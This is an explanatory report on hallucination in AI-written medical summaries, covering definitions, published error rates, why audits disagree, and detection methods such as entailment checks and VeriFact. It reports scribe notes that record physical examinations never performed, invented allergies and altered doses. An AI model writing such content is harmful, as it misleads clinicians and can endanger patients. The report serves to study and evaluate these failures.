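# Hallucination in AI-written medical summaries, and calibration methods meant to reduce it

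## What is a hallucination in a medical summary?

Hospitals and clinics use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to condense medical text. A model may turn a conversation into a visit note, or weeks of hospital records into a few paragraphs. It sometimes writes a sentence that the source text doesn't support, which researchers call a hallucination. The sentence may contain invented information or contradict the source. Researchers use the name "calibration" for several of the methods proposed to reduce hallucination. These methods work in quite different ways, and one can improve a summary in other respects without making it more faithful to the patient's record.

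### The summaries and who reads them

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. The notes are used for clinical documentation and eventually billing, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), so their readers include people who never treat the patient. Many notes follow the SOAP format: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (what the clinician observes or measures), Assessment (what the clinician thinks is wrong) and Plan. Readers use the section a sentence appears in to infer how the clinician came to know it. If a rash is listed under Objective, for example, they assume that someone looked at it.

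The central part of a discharge summary is the hospital course, a narrative of what happened between admission and discharge. A model that drafts it may have to read every note staff wrote during the stay. Ye, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *CuraView* that the summary then guides medication and follow-up after the patient goes home. A mistake in it therefore directly affects later decisions. The summary's reader is often a family doctor who saw none of the stay.

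A radiology report has a findings section, which describes what the radiologist saw on the images, and a shorter conclusion called the impression. To summarise the report, the model receives the findings and writes the impression for the doctor who ordered the scan. Confusing left and right is enough of an error that it can harm the patient. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* covers a related task, summarising reports of clot removal in stroke patients. Almost 45% of all hallucinations in that study were errors about the side of the blood vessel.

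### Models, prompts and scores

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, appends it and repeats. To compute with words, it first converts each into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Words that people use in similar ways have similar embeddings. The rest of the computation depends on other numbers called weights, often billions of them. Developers set the weights during training by adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well.

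The prompt is the text that a user or a piece of software gives the model. It contains the instructions and, in this case, the source, meaning the record, report or transcript to summarise. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) includes prompts from its own experiments with visit notes, one of which contains the line "DO NOT ADD any content that isn't specifically mentioned IN THE TRANSCRIPT". Changing the prompt does not change the model's weights, but fine-tuning does, because a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as records paired with good summaries. Researchers who keep the weights fixed call the model "frozen", and they can then steer it only from outside, mostly through what they feed into it.

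To train a model or score its output, researchers often use a reference summary, one that a human wrote from the same source. The commonest score is ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that two summaries share. Suppose the reference is "no evidence of pneumonia" and the model writes "evidence of pneumonia". All three of the model's words occur in the reference (precision 3/3), and three of the reference's four words occur in the model's version (recall 3/4). The standard way of combining the two gives

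ROUGE-1 = 2 × (1 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.86

out of a possible 1, for a summary that reverses the finding. "Lungs clear of infection" would earn 0.25, because it shares only the word "of" with the reference. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words and ROUGE-L the longest sequence in the same order, and neither cures the problem.

The reference note can be wrong too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written reference notes against transcripts of the same consultations. By their standard, all 98 had at least one material discrepancy. Some discrepancies were omissions, some were plain errors, and others stated a doctor's guess as fact, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. A model that reproduced such a note word for word would still get a perfect ROUGE score.

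### Faithfulness, truth and omission

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, even where the source is wrong. For example, if a record wrongly lists a patient as a smoker, a summary that calls the patient a non-smoker is unfaithful, even though it is correct.

Some researchers count unsupported claims and false claims together. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) scores a response as containing a hallucination if any claim in it is unsupported by the input or medically false. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, use a broader definition that includes any misleading medical content a model generates. That makes sense for a system that answers medical questions, where there may be no source to be faithful to. But a summary that accurately repeats an error in the record could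 then be counted as containing a hallucination. For summaries, it is more useful to define a hallucination narrowly, as a statement that the source does not support.

An invented case shows how the categories work. A family doctor writes:

> Woman, 68. Dry cough for three days, no fever. Takes metformin 500 mg twice a day. No known drug allergies. Chest clear. Advised rest and fluids, and to come back if she becomes breathless.

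A model's summary of this note might contain any of the following sentences.

| Sentence in the summary | Relation to the note |
|---|---|
| She has had a dry cough for three days. | Supported |
| She is allergic to penicillin. | Contradicted: the note has "no known drug allergies" |
| Her father died of a heart attack. | Invented: nothing in the note bears on it |
| She has type 2 diabetes. | Reasonable inference from the metformin |
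| People over 65 should have a flu vaccine every year. | True in general, absent from the note |

The penicillin allergy is the easiest to prove wrong, because a checker can point to the line it conflicts with. The father's heart attack conflicts with no line and might have happened. To call it unsupported, a checker has to search the entire source and find nothing about it, and a hospital record can be very long. The flu vaccine sentence would be fine on a leaflet, but under Plan in this woman's note it would record advice that her doctor never gave.

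A summary can also be faithful to its source but dangerous because of an omission, meaning medically important source content that it leaves out. A summary that covered only the cough and the metformin would contain no hallucination, but it would omit the instruction to return if breathless. A model can eliminate hallucinations by writing almost nothing, so a hallucination rate means little unless evaluators also count omissions.

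Researchers divide hallucinations into types. Asgari and colleagues had doctors check model-written visit notes sentence by sentence. Of the 191 hallucinated sentences they found, 43% were fabrications, 30% were errors of negation (such as recording a symptom the patient had denied), 17% were errors of context, and 10% were claims about causes. The doctors rated 84 of the 191 as "major", meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Ye and colleagues instead sort hallucinations by subject, with separate classes for wrong diagnoses, medications, test results, measurements and dates, as well as reversed negations and invented events. In one of their examples, 81 mg of aspirin becomes 325 mg.

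Commercial products often make stranger errors than the textbook ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three ambient scribes. One note recorded a heart tracing as done that day, though the clinic still had to book it. A scribe attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother. Another patient's name was inaudible on the recording, and the scribe gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and the note recorded the splint as applied. Fox and colleagues could not fit that last error into any published scheme. The scribe didn't invent the splint, since the clinician had mentioned it, and the error isn't a typical case of turning a "no" into a "yes" either.

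A summary can get every word right and still change the meaning. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* describes a patient who had been harming themselves with paracetamol, which is toxic to the liver in overdose. The psychiatrist noted that the urge to self-punish had gone and wrote "no more taking Paracetamol". The model wrote that the patient no longer takes paracetamol, which a psychiatrist could read as meaning that the patient had stopped a prescribed medicine. A checker that compared the two texts fact by fact would probably miss the change.

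### Does a reasonable inference count?

People who agree about the penicillin allergy and the dead father can still disagree about whether the diabetes is a hallucination. The woman's note mentions metformin but contains no diagnosis. Metformin is a diabetes drug, and most clinicians reading the note would assume that she has the disease. But doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome, and sometimes to people who are only at risk of diabetes.

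On the strict view, the sentence is a hallucination because the source does not state it. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* uses a definition of this type, which counts any generated content without support in the transcript. A checker can apply it by comparing the two texts, without making medical judgments, but the resulting count mixes very different things. *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* counted a mention of disturbed sleep in a depressed patient as a hallucination because the interview notes did not contain it. The same total included a mistranslation from Korean that turned a "mother" into a "grandmother". Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, and differences in definition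 are one reason to distrust comparisons between them.

The other view allows the inferences that a clinician would make. Its fullest defence is *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, April 2026), a study of SOAP notes by Augnito's research team. Augnito sells a transcription product with SOAP templates (Elion's profile, *Augnito Ambient*), so it has an interest in a lower count of hallucinations.

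The team took 100 anonymised transcripts of consultations, in specialties from cardiology to family medicine, and had a language model write a SOAP note from each. They then listed the facts in each transcript and the claims in each note, and had an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether another model's statements have support) mark each claim as supported or hallucinated. They did this under two sets of rules.

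Under the literal rules, the judge had to mark any claim not directly stated in the conversation as hallucinated. The second set of rules allowed paraphrases, equivalent drug names, stock clinical phrases and any reasonable medical inference. The judge also received matching entries from medical reference works, including SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms, and ICD-10, the international list of diagnosis codes. Before flagging a claim, it had to look for support in the facts for all four SOAP sections. It still had to flag a drug or dose with no equivalent in the transcript, a test that nobody mentioned, a diagnosis that was neither stated nor inferable from the symptoms, and any contradiction.

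The mean hallucination rate fell from 35.2% under the literal rules to 9.1% under the tolerant ones. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. Vachhani and colleagues conclude that literal checking mostly penalizes sound clinical writing. They also warn that training models to lower the literal count may suppress reasoning that a good note needs.

The literal judge was clearly wrong to flag "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and to flag lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril. Accepting synonyms like these also lowers the rate, so the drop from 35.2% to 9.1% does not measure the effect of allowing inferences alone. The team changed the instructions, the reference material and the search across sections at the same time. They do not report how many of the reclassified claims were inferences, name the models, or give the number of annotators.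 The judge's 9.1% is close to the annotators' 10.4%, but the judge and the annotators may have flagged different sentences.

The paper prints one case in full. A man has burning stomach pain and has taken ibuprofen daily for six months. His doctor orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers, and starts a drug to protect the stomach, but names no diagnosis. The Assessment in the model's note begins "Peptic ulcer disease", and the tolerant judge accepted it. The judge also accepted "Alert, in no acute distress", on the grounds that this is a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, although the transcript contains no vital signs. The note gives the man's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years (one pack-year is a pack a day for a year), but the transcript doesn't include his age or how much he smoked, only that he smoked for about fifteen years.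 The paper's table of claims from this case leaves out both details. As evidence that the tolerant judge still catches real fabrications, the table includes a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither is in the printed note.

"In no acute distress" is a minor detail, but a reader who sees it under Objective will assume that somebody looked. The main reply to the tolerant view is that an inference written down as an observation can mislead whoever reads it next. Fox and colleagues found a more obvious version in their audit of scribes, where two of the three products turned the patient's own account into examination findings for ten consultations in which no examination took place. In one of these telephone calls, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still had a physical-examination section with a description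 of the rash. The description may well have been accurate, but it was in the part of the note that "a later reader treats as observed fact", and a doctor who compared the rash with it a week later would be relying on an examination that never happened.

The later reader may also be another model. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, give the example of a doctor who writes "local recurrence unlikely" about a cancer only because the patient keeps asking. A model could read this as a possibility the doctor is seriously weighing. To see what happens once such a possibility is in the record, they had one model insert a diagnosis into the notes from 300 hospital admissions. The diagnosis was not in the original record and was worded as an open possibility. A second model then wrote the hospital course from the altered notes.

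The inserted diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of the summaries when it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. These figures exclude cases where the model also mentioned the condition without the insertion. Standard quality scores showed no detectable change. The model nearly always kept the hedge, but this may not prevent harm. A clinician who reviewed a sample found seven carried-over diagnoses that were truly unsupported, and judged five of them likely to lead to needless tests or a change in care. The insertions were artificial and the records predate AI documentation, so the percentages can't be applied to hospitals today. The inserted diagnoses also had no basis, whereas the diabetes has a fairly good one. The experiment is evidence about the harm a bad inference can do, but it doesn't measure how often models make bad inferences.

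A middle rule depends on what the reader will come to believe. Fox and colleagues publish a judge's prompt that allows "light synthesis", so "heart sounds clear" may become "no murmurs, gallops, or rubs". The judge flags a claim if it would give a clinician a meaningfully different understanding than the transcript supports. In one of the prompt's examples, a patient has had chest pain for perhaps a year, and the doctor orders a heart tracing and a stress test. Writing "stable angina" in the note fails, because the tests are meant to find out whether the patient has angina. By the same reasoning, "peptic ulcer disease" should fail, yet Vachhani and colleagues present it as a valid inference. Better wording would often resolve the disagreement. For example, "Possible peptic ulcer, *H. pylori* test ordered" tells the next doctor what is suspected without presenting it as a confirmed diagnosis.

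Other definitions grade how well a statement is supported instead of asking for a yes or no. Ye and colleagues use four grades. Diabetes inferred from long-term metformin gets the second, weak support, which they do not count as a hallucination. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from Abridge, another scribe company, has five grades. Under its grades, the metformin case is a "reasonable inference", which most clinicians would feel confident making, rather than a "questionable" one, which most would not. Abridge concedes that clinicians may disagree about which inferences are reasonable and which are questionable, and there is some evidence that they do. In a vendor study by Bergman and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, ten outside clinicians judged whether an automated checker's flags were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1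 is complete agreement.

In Australia, the question also matters legally. Fox and colleagues report that the regulator there does not apply medical device rules to a scribe that only transcribes, but does apply them to one that generates a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician did not state. That appears to include a scribe that adds "peptic ulcer disease" unprompted.

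## How often do the summaries contain errors, and why do the counts differ?

The lowest hallucination rate in the published range, 1.47% of sentences, comes from Asgari and colleagues. They had GPT-4 write visit notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and recruited 50 doctors to check the notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 contained a hallucination. The doctors also looked for relevant content missing from the notes, and marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%, as omitted.

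Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%), and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That may be true of individual errors, but omissions were so much more common that the doctors found more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments started from the prompts in its own product. The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments with 25 notes each. Most of the experiments tried a different prompt or procedure, and in one of the 18 clinicians wrote the notes, so the average isn't the error rate of any particular system that a clinic could have used. One prompt led to 3 hallucinations in its 25 notes. In another experiment, the model first broke the transcript into a list of facts and then wrote from the list, and the doctors found 54 hallucinations,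 more than a quarter of the total.

### From sentences to notes

Nobody reads one sentence of a visit note and stops. A doctor who signs the note, or relies on it later, wants to know how likely it is that the whole note is free of hallucinations. Suppose that each sentence has the same chance *p* of containing one, and that an error in one sentence makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all *N* sentences are clean is then (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one hallucination is

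1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Asgari and colleagues' notes had 12,999 / 450 ≈ 28.9 sentences on average, which gives

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^28.9 ≈ 0.35

About one note in three would contain a hallucination. The same calculation for major hallucinations alone, with *p* = 84 / 12,999, gives about 17%, or one note in six. The chance of an error rises with length. At the overall rate per sentence, a 100-sentence summary would have a 77% chance of containing at least one hallucination.

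The 35% estimate is weak because it assumes that errors are independent. If a model misunderstands who is speaking, it may get five sentences wrong in one note and none in the next four. The same total of 191 hallucinations could come from 191 notes with one each, which is 42% of the notes, or from about seven notes in which every sentence is wrong. The experiments clearly differed from each other, and calculating separately for the 25 notes with 54 hallucinations, assuming they were of average length, lowers the estimate to 31%. Clustering among the other notes would lower it further.

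The conversion matters when comparing this study with Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), who report hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. Their headline figure is almost thirty times as high, although both teams used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Most of the apparent disagreement arises because this study counted sentences and theirs counted whole documents. When this study's figure is converted to an estimated 35% of notes, it is not far from their 42% of summaries.

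Williams and colleagues drew 100 emergency visits at random from the records of the University of California, San Francisco. For each visit, the model received one clinician's note, typically about 800 words long, and condensed it to about 235 words. The prompt prohibited adding anything that was not in the note. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary. Besides the hallucinations, they found that 47% of the summaries omitted relevant information and only a third had no errors. GPT-3.5, the older model in the study, hallucinated in 64% of its summaries.

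The residents used "hallucination" more narrowly than this report does. When a summary contradicted correct information in the note, they recorded an "inaccuracy" instead, and 10% of GPT-4's summaries had one. Between 42% and 52% of the summaries had at least one of the two kinds of error, depending on how many had both.

On the other hand, some hallucinations came from how the hospital had prepared the data. It had blanked out parts of the notes to protect privacy, and in 15 of the 48 hallucinations that the team categorised, GPT-4 had filled in a blank. An ordinary working record would not have those gaps. The model also invented follow-up with specialists in 11 cases, and in seven it added advice about when to return to the emergency department.

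One emergency physician scored how much harm each GPT-4 error could do, from 0 for none to 7 for death. The mean score was 0.57, and hallucinations scored lower on average (0.42) than omissions (0.67). But the physician gave a 6 to one error, in which GPT-4 filled a blank with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably due to a stroke, for a patient who had a migraine. The worst omissions scored 4, and one of them left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for stroke.

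GPT-4 is now several generations old, so neither study's rate applies to current models. Williams and colleagues also used a fairly easy sample, since they left out notes too long to fit into GPT-3.5 and every patient admitted to hospital.

### Summaries of longer records

In August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues released a preprint about IP Insights, an Epic tool that works inside the hospital record and has to find the relevant notes before it can summarise a hospital stay. They studied it across a seven-hospital health system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual claims, and an automated detector flagged 11.79% of the claims as hallucinated. That is about 60 claims and seven flags per summary.

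Yesil Science describes the flagged claims as "fabricated", which is too strong for the output of an automated detector. Physicians agreed with the detector on 96.95% of claims in a validation set, but the set had only five summaries and 295 claims, so the figure depends on nine disagreements. If all nine were false alarms and the same proportion of claims were false alarms elsewhere, the true hallucination rate would be nearer 9%. Hallucinations that the detector missed would raise it.

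The tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other heavily, so those notes could contain more than 5.8% of the information. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study that put duplication across successive notes at 54 to 78%. Still, the tool can't report a fact that appears only in a note it never read. It was also inconsistent. When it summarised the same case twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so a doctor who checks one draft learns little about the next.

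Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, also found a much higher rate than Asgari and colleagues, although they used that team's error categories. They compared 11 discharge summaries from a general hospital in Kyoto with the patients' records. Nine summaries had at least one error. Together they contained 19 hallucinations, ten of them major, and one omission. That is about 1.7 hallucinations per summary, compared with 0.4 per note in Asgari and colleagues' study. The summaries came from Ubie, a commercial service that does not disclose which model it runs. Eleven summaries are too few for a reliable rate, and Nakano and Imura checked the summaries themselves.

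Other studies report how often clinicians had to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* tested GPT-4o on patients' charts. Clinicians needed to correct errors in 40% of cases and found the summary not thorough enough in 45%.

The most favourable report on a hospital tool comes from the institution that built it. Stanford (2026) describes the discharge summaries from its pilot as safe, with rare errors. TechTarget reports that the tool ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than GPT-4 but no longer current, and that 11 hospital physicians took part over ten weeks. They received a new draft every night and could choose whether to use it. "Rare" could refer to sentences, summaries or serious harm, and the arithmetic above shows how much the count depends on which is meant.

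### What three commercial scribes got wrong

Fox and colleagues' audit is the best evidence on recent commercial products. They collected 565 notes, most in August 2026 and the rest in June. All three AI scribes wrote up the same consultations, and one wrote two notes per consultation because the team tested two of its templates.

A language model checked every note twelve times, looking for a specific kind of mistake on eleven of the passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each of these against the full transcript, and a third model broke ties. The 618 findings that survived were in 177 notes, 31.3% of the total.

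That figure includes omissions, which made up 23% of the findings, and text in the wrong section, so it is not a hallucination rate. It also depends on which consultations were used. Verified errors appeared in 43.4% of notes from the recorded British consultations, which came from the same collection that Asgari and colleagues used, but in less than 20% of notes from the scenarios that Fox and colleagues wrote themselves.

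The audit also allows a rough check of the independence assumption. Several passes often caught the same mistake, and the team estimates that the 618 findings amount to about 265 distinct errors. If 265 errors fell at random on 565 notes, they would affect about 37% of them. Errors actually affected 31.3% of the notes, so they clustered somewhat. A different way of merging duplicates gives at least 352 distinct errors, which would imply much stronger clustering.

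The largest group of findings, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medicines. A clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note halved the dose. Another patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the scribe listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack, so this invented allergy could lead someone to withhold a treatment the patient needs.

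Another 93 findings were invented names or sexes. For example, one note described a patient who had introduced himself as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". A scribe connected to the patient's record would usually have these details. It would also have the date of the visit, which is needed to turn "yesterday" into a calendar date, as the tested products sometimes did. Fox and colleagues therefore recalculated the rate without invented identities and dates, and it fell to 24.8%, or about one note in four.

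The physical examinations recorded for telephone calls are among 42 findings from ten consultations. The team graded all 42 as critical, meaning they could plausibly affect treatment or safety. The team can't say how often telephone calls lead to such notes, because the collection doesn't reliably label which consultations were remote. A related error was recording a home temperature reading of 37°C as an observed measurement of 13.7°C.

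The scribes also recorded plans as if someone had already carried them out. A clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. One product often left out the diagnosis, and it accounted for all 53 findings in this group. In one case the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note contained the advice for gastroenteritis but no diagnosis.

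Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need checking. Tortus AI has an interest in showing that its notes are safe. Fox and colleagues published the prompts, the code, and their findings with supporting quotations from the transcripts, so others can challenge individual decisions. They withheld the scribes' notes because of the products' terms of service.

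### The same notes under different instructions

Fox and colleagues took 115 of the audited notes, in which the first model had proposed 1,295 possible errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review those possible errors again, changing only the instruction.

Under the original instruction, the model had to reject a proposed error if it could defend the note at all, for example because the wording was a paraphrase or a justified inference, or because the mistake had no clinical importance. It also had to reject the error if it was uncertain. Under the new instruction, the model had to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

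| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient towards the proposed error | 79.0% | 96.5% |

So the measured error rate for the same notes can be 28% or 97%. The count also depends on the model. GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 made little difference to the total.

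Results under the two instructions differed most for complaints about text in the wrong section. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of these complaints, and the reviewer with the new instruction upheld 88.5%. This difference makes sense because a misplaced sentence may be accurate, and so easy to defend, but most people would still move it before signing the note.

The 79.0% is a share of the errors a model had already proposed, not of the notes' content. The experiment also doesn't establish which standard is correct. Two clinicians, one of them an author, reviewed samples without knowing what the panel had decided. They upheld 32 of 33 verified findings, but they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. Either the strict panel rejects many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a suspected error. Because the clinicians rejected only one of the 46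 items, the samples can't distinguish between these explanations.

Strictness also changes which errors seem most common. In earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions account for between 54% and 86% of errors, compared with 23% in their own audit. Their panel upheld about a quarter of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. A reviewer can settle whether something was fabricated by searching the transcript, but confirming an omission requires judging what the note should have contained. The panel also counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note, which was the reason for ten of the rejections in a sample of 40 rejected omissions.

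In one of the earlier audits, Taylor and colleagues found at least one omission in 18% of notes. Fox and colleagues' figure, counted the same way, is 15.4%. The agreement may be partly luck, because physicians in Taylor and colleagues' audit reviewed their own notes, but it suggests that audits would disagree less if they used the same unit.

The effect also appears with methods other than Composo's. The hallucination rate that Vachhani and colleagues measured in SOAP notes fell sharply when they gave their judge more tolerant rules. Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor study by Bergman and colleagues in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2% of the same notes. If a hospital sees an error rate of 6% from one vendor and 24% from another, the difference could come from how the notes were checked.

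### How clinicians' own summaries compare

An error rate for AI summaries is hard to act on without the rate for the summaries clinicians would otherwise write. Fox and colleagues collected no clinician-written notes in the scribe audit, so they can't tell whether the scribes made documentation worse. But they cite a direct comparison by Palm and colleagues (2025), in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same consultations. Palm and colleagues all had ties to the vendor whose scribe they tested.

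Each reviewer in that study answered a single yes-or-no question about hallucination. Fox and colleagues object that the reviewers found hallucinations in a fifth of physicians' notes, so the results reflect the reviewers' standard as much as the scribe's performance. This is a good reason to distrust 31% as an absolute rate, but a weaker reason to distrust the difference of 11 percentage points, because the reviewers applied the same question to both sets of notes. The vendor's commercial interest also makes a result unfavourable to its own product more credible.

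Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, found almost the same number of inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries as in doctors'. Seven doctors invented 70 general-practice records, each containing ten consultations. GPT-4 and a doctor separately summarised each record in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both summaries. In their comments, the raters identified 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'.

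The raters called only one of these a hallucination. GPT-4 had written that a doctor raised a patient's diabetes medication because of worsening control, but the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the lower dose. The raters thought GPT-4 was less likely than the doctors to omit important information, but they complained much more often about superfluous detail in its summaries. Overall, they slightly preferred the doctors' summaries, by 7.39 to 7.00 out of 10.

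The counts of 11 and 12 came from optional comments, so the raters may have missed or ignored other errors. The raters were also co-authors of the study. They were not told who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time. The summaries date from the winter of 2023–24.

In Asgari and colleagues' experiment, clinician-written notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. They also say that their best prompts brought errors below human rates, citing an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. This second comparison is weaker than it sounds, partly because different people counted the errors in the two studies. Also, for one of the two best prompts, they cite 10 major omissions in 25 notes, but there were 74 minor ones too, which brings the total to 3.4 omissions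 per note, only a little below four.

Comparisons on hospital stays look worse for the models. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* covers 100 stays. Reviewers liked the model's summaries as much as the physicians', but the model's were more likely to contain errors. The potential for harm was low. NYU Langone Health tested a tool inside Epic's record system on another 100 admissions. Senior physicians also found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts than in the physician-written ones, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

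Studies in emergency medicine differ on whether physicians or models write more accurate summaries. In the 2024 study *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.52 for the model's, and also scored higher for patient safety. But in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a blinded comparison of one-line patient summaries, raters judged the model's more accurate and more complete. An earlier study, *Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), also found that its adapted models hallucinated less often than human experts.

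Length may explain part of the difference. Models came out ahead on the one-line summaries and about even on the 100-word summaries, but their drafts covering whole hospital stays contained more errors than the physicians' versions. A long summary has more sentences that could contain errors, and its source is usually longer too. But these studies also used different models, prompts and raters, and none of them varied length alone.

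## How can an unsupported statement be detected?

People can check a summary against its source, but this is slow. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested an automatic fact-checker by having three clinicians check each of 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays. The clinicians' work took 1,618 hours, or almost two and a half minutes per check. Hospitals can't spend that long on every summary, so researchers have built automatic detectors, and each kind misses different errors.

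### Matching words and concepts

ROUGE, which scores word overlap with a reference summary, is the oldest of these tools and the worst at detecting unsupported statements. As the pneumonia example showed, it can give a high score to a summary that reverses a finding, and the penalty for a missing word shrinks as the text gets longer. A copy of a 235-word reference with one "no" missing would still score 0.998 out of 1. ROUGE also needs a reference summary, which nobody has written for a new patient. BERTScore, a later metric, compares embeddings instead of exact words and so gives credit for synonyms, but *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a paper on evaluating discharge summaries, lists both among the scores that often miss clinical nuance.

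A concept-matching detector searches a summary for medical terms that are absent from the source, so it needs no reference summary. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) used one on 4,500 lay-language summaries of synthetic menstrual-health records. Their software extracted the disease names from each summary, discarded any that the text negated, and flagged the summary if a remaining disease did not appear in the record. The flag rate rose when the team gave the models instructions meant to keep them faithful, which suggested that the instructions had made the summaries less faithful.

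When the team read the flagged summaries, they found that nearly all the flags were for "pregnancy" or "ectopic pregnancy" in passages that explained ovulation or fertile days. Without those two terms, the rate fell to zero for two of the three models and to at most 0.6% for the third.

This kind of detector can catch a drug that nobody mentioned, but it misses errors that use terms from the source, such as a halved dose, a left-right swap, or a grandmother's cancer attributed to the mother.

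### Testing whether the source implies a sentence

An entailment model is a language model, usually a small one, trained to judge whether one text implies another. It takes a premise (here the source) and a hypothesis (a sentence from the summary) and computes probabilities for three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. If a note records no known drug allergies, the model should label "She is allergic to penicillin" a contradiction. It should label "Her father died of a heart attack" neutral, because the note neither implies it nor rules it out.

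In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trials this way, using the trial's registry record as the premise and testing each sentence of the summary separately. A sentence passed if its entailment probability exceeded 0.5, and the summary's faithfulness score was the share of sentences that passed. A long sentence with four correct facts and one invented one still passes or fails as a whole.

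Ayadi and colleagues avoided this by splitting each summary into single facts before testing them. On average, 24.2% of a summary's facts failed when the models had no special instructions, compared with 18.8% when they were instructed to stay close to the evidence.

These percentages depend on the accuracy of the entailment model, and Ayadi and colleagues cite several reasons to doubt it. The datasets for clinical entailment contain accidental patterns that can reveal the right label, which inflates models' test results. Accuracy also falls on text that differs from the training data. The choice of premise matters too, because some of the summaries included lay definitions from a glossary, which no patient's record would contain, so the team had to check them against the glossary as well. Many entailment models also accept only a few hundred words at a time, far less than a hospital record,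 so the relevant passages have to be selected first.

### Checking each fact against the record

VeriFact selects the passages with a search and then leaves the decision to an LLM judge. It works in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the summary as single claims, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease". In another version of the system, software splits the summary into whole sentences instead.
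2. The system splits every note in the patient's record in the same way and stores the pieces as embeddings.
3. For each claim, a search retrieves the most similar facts from the record, up to 50 of them.
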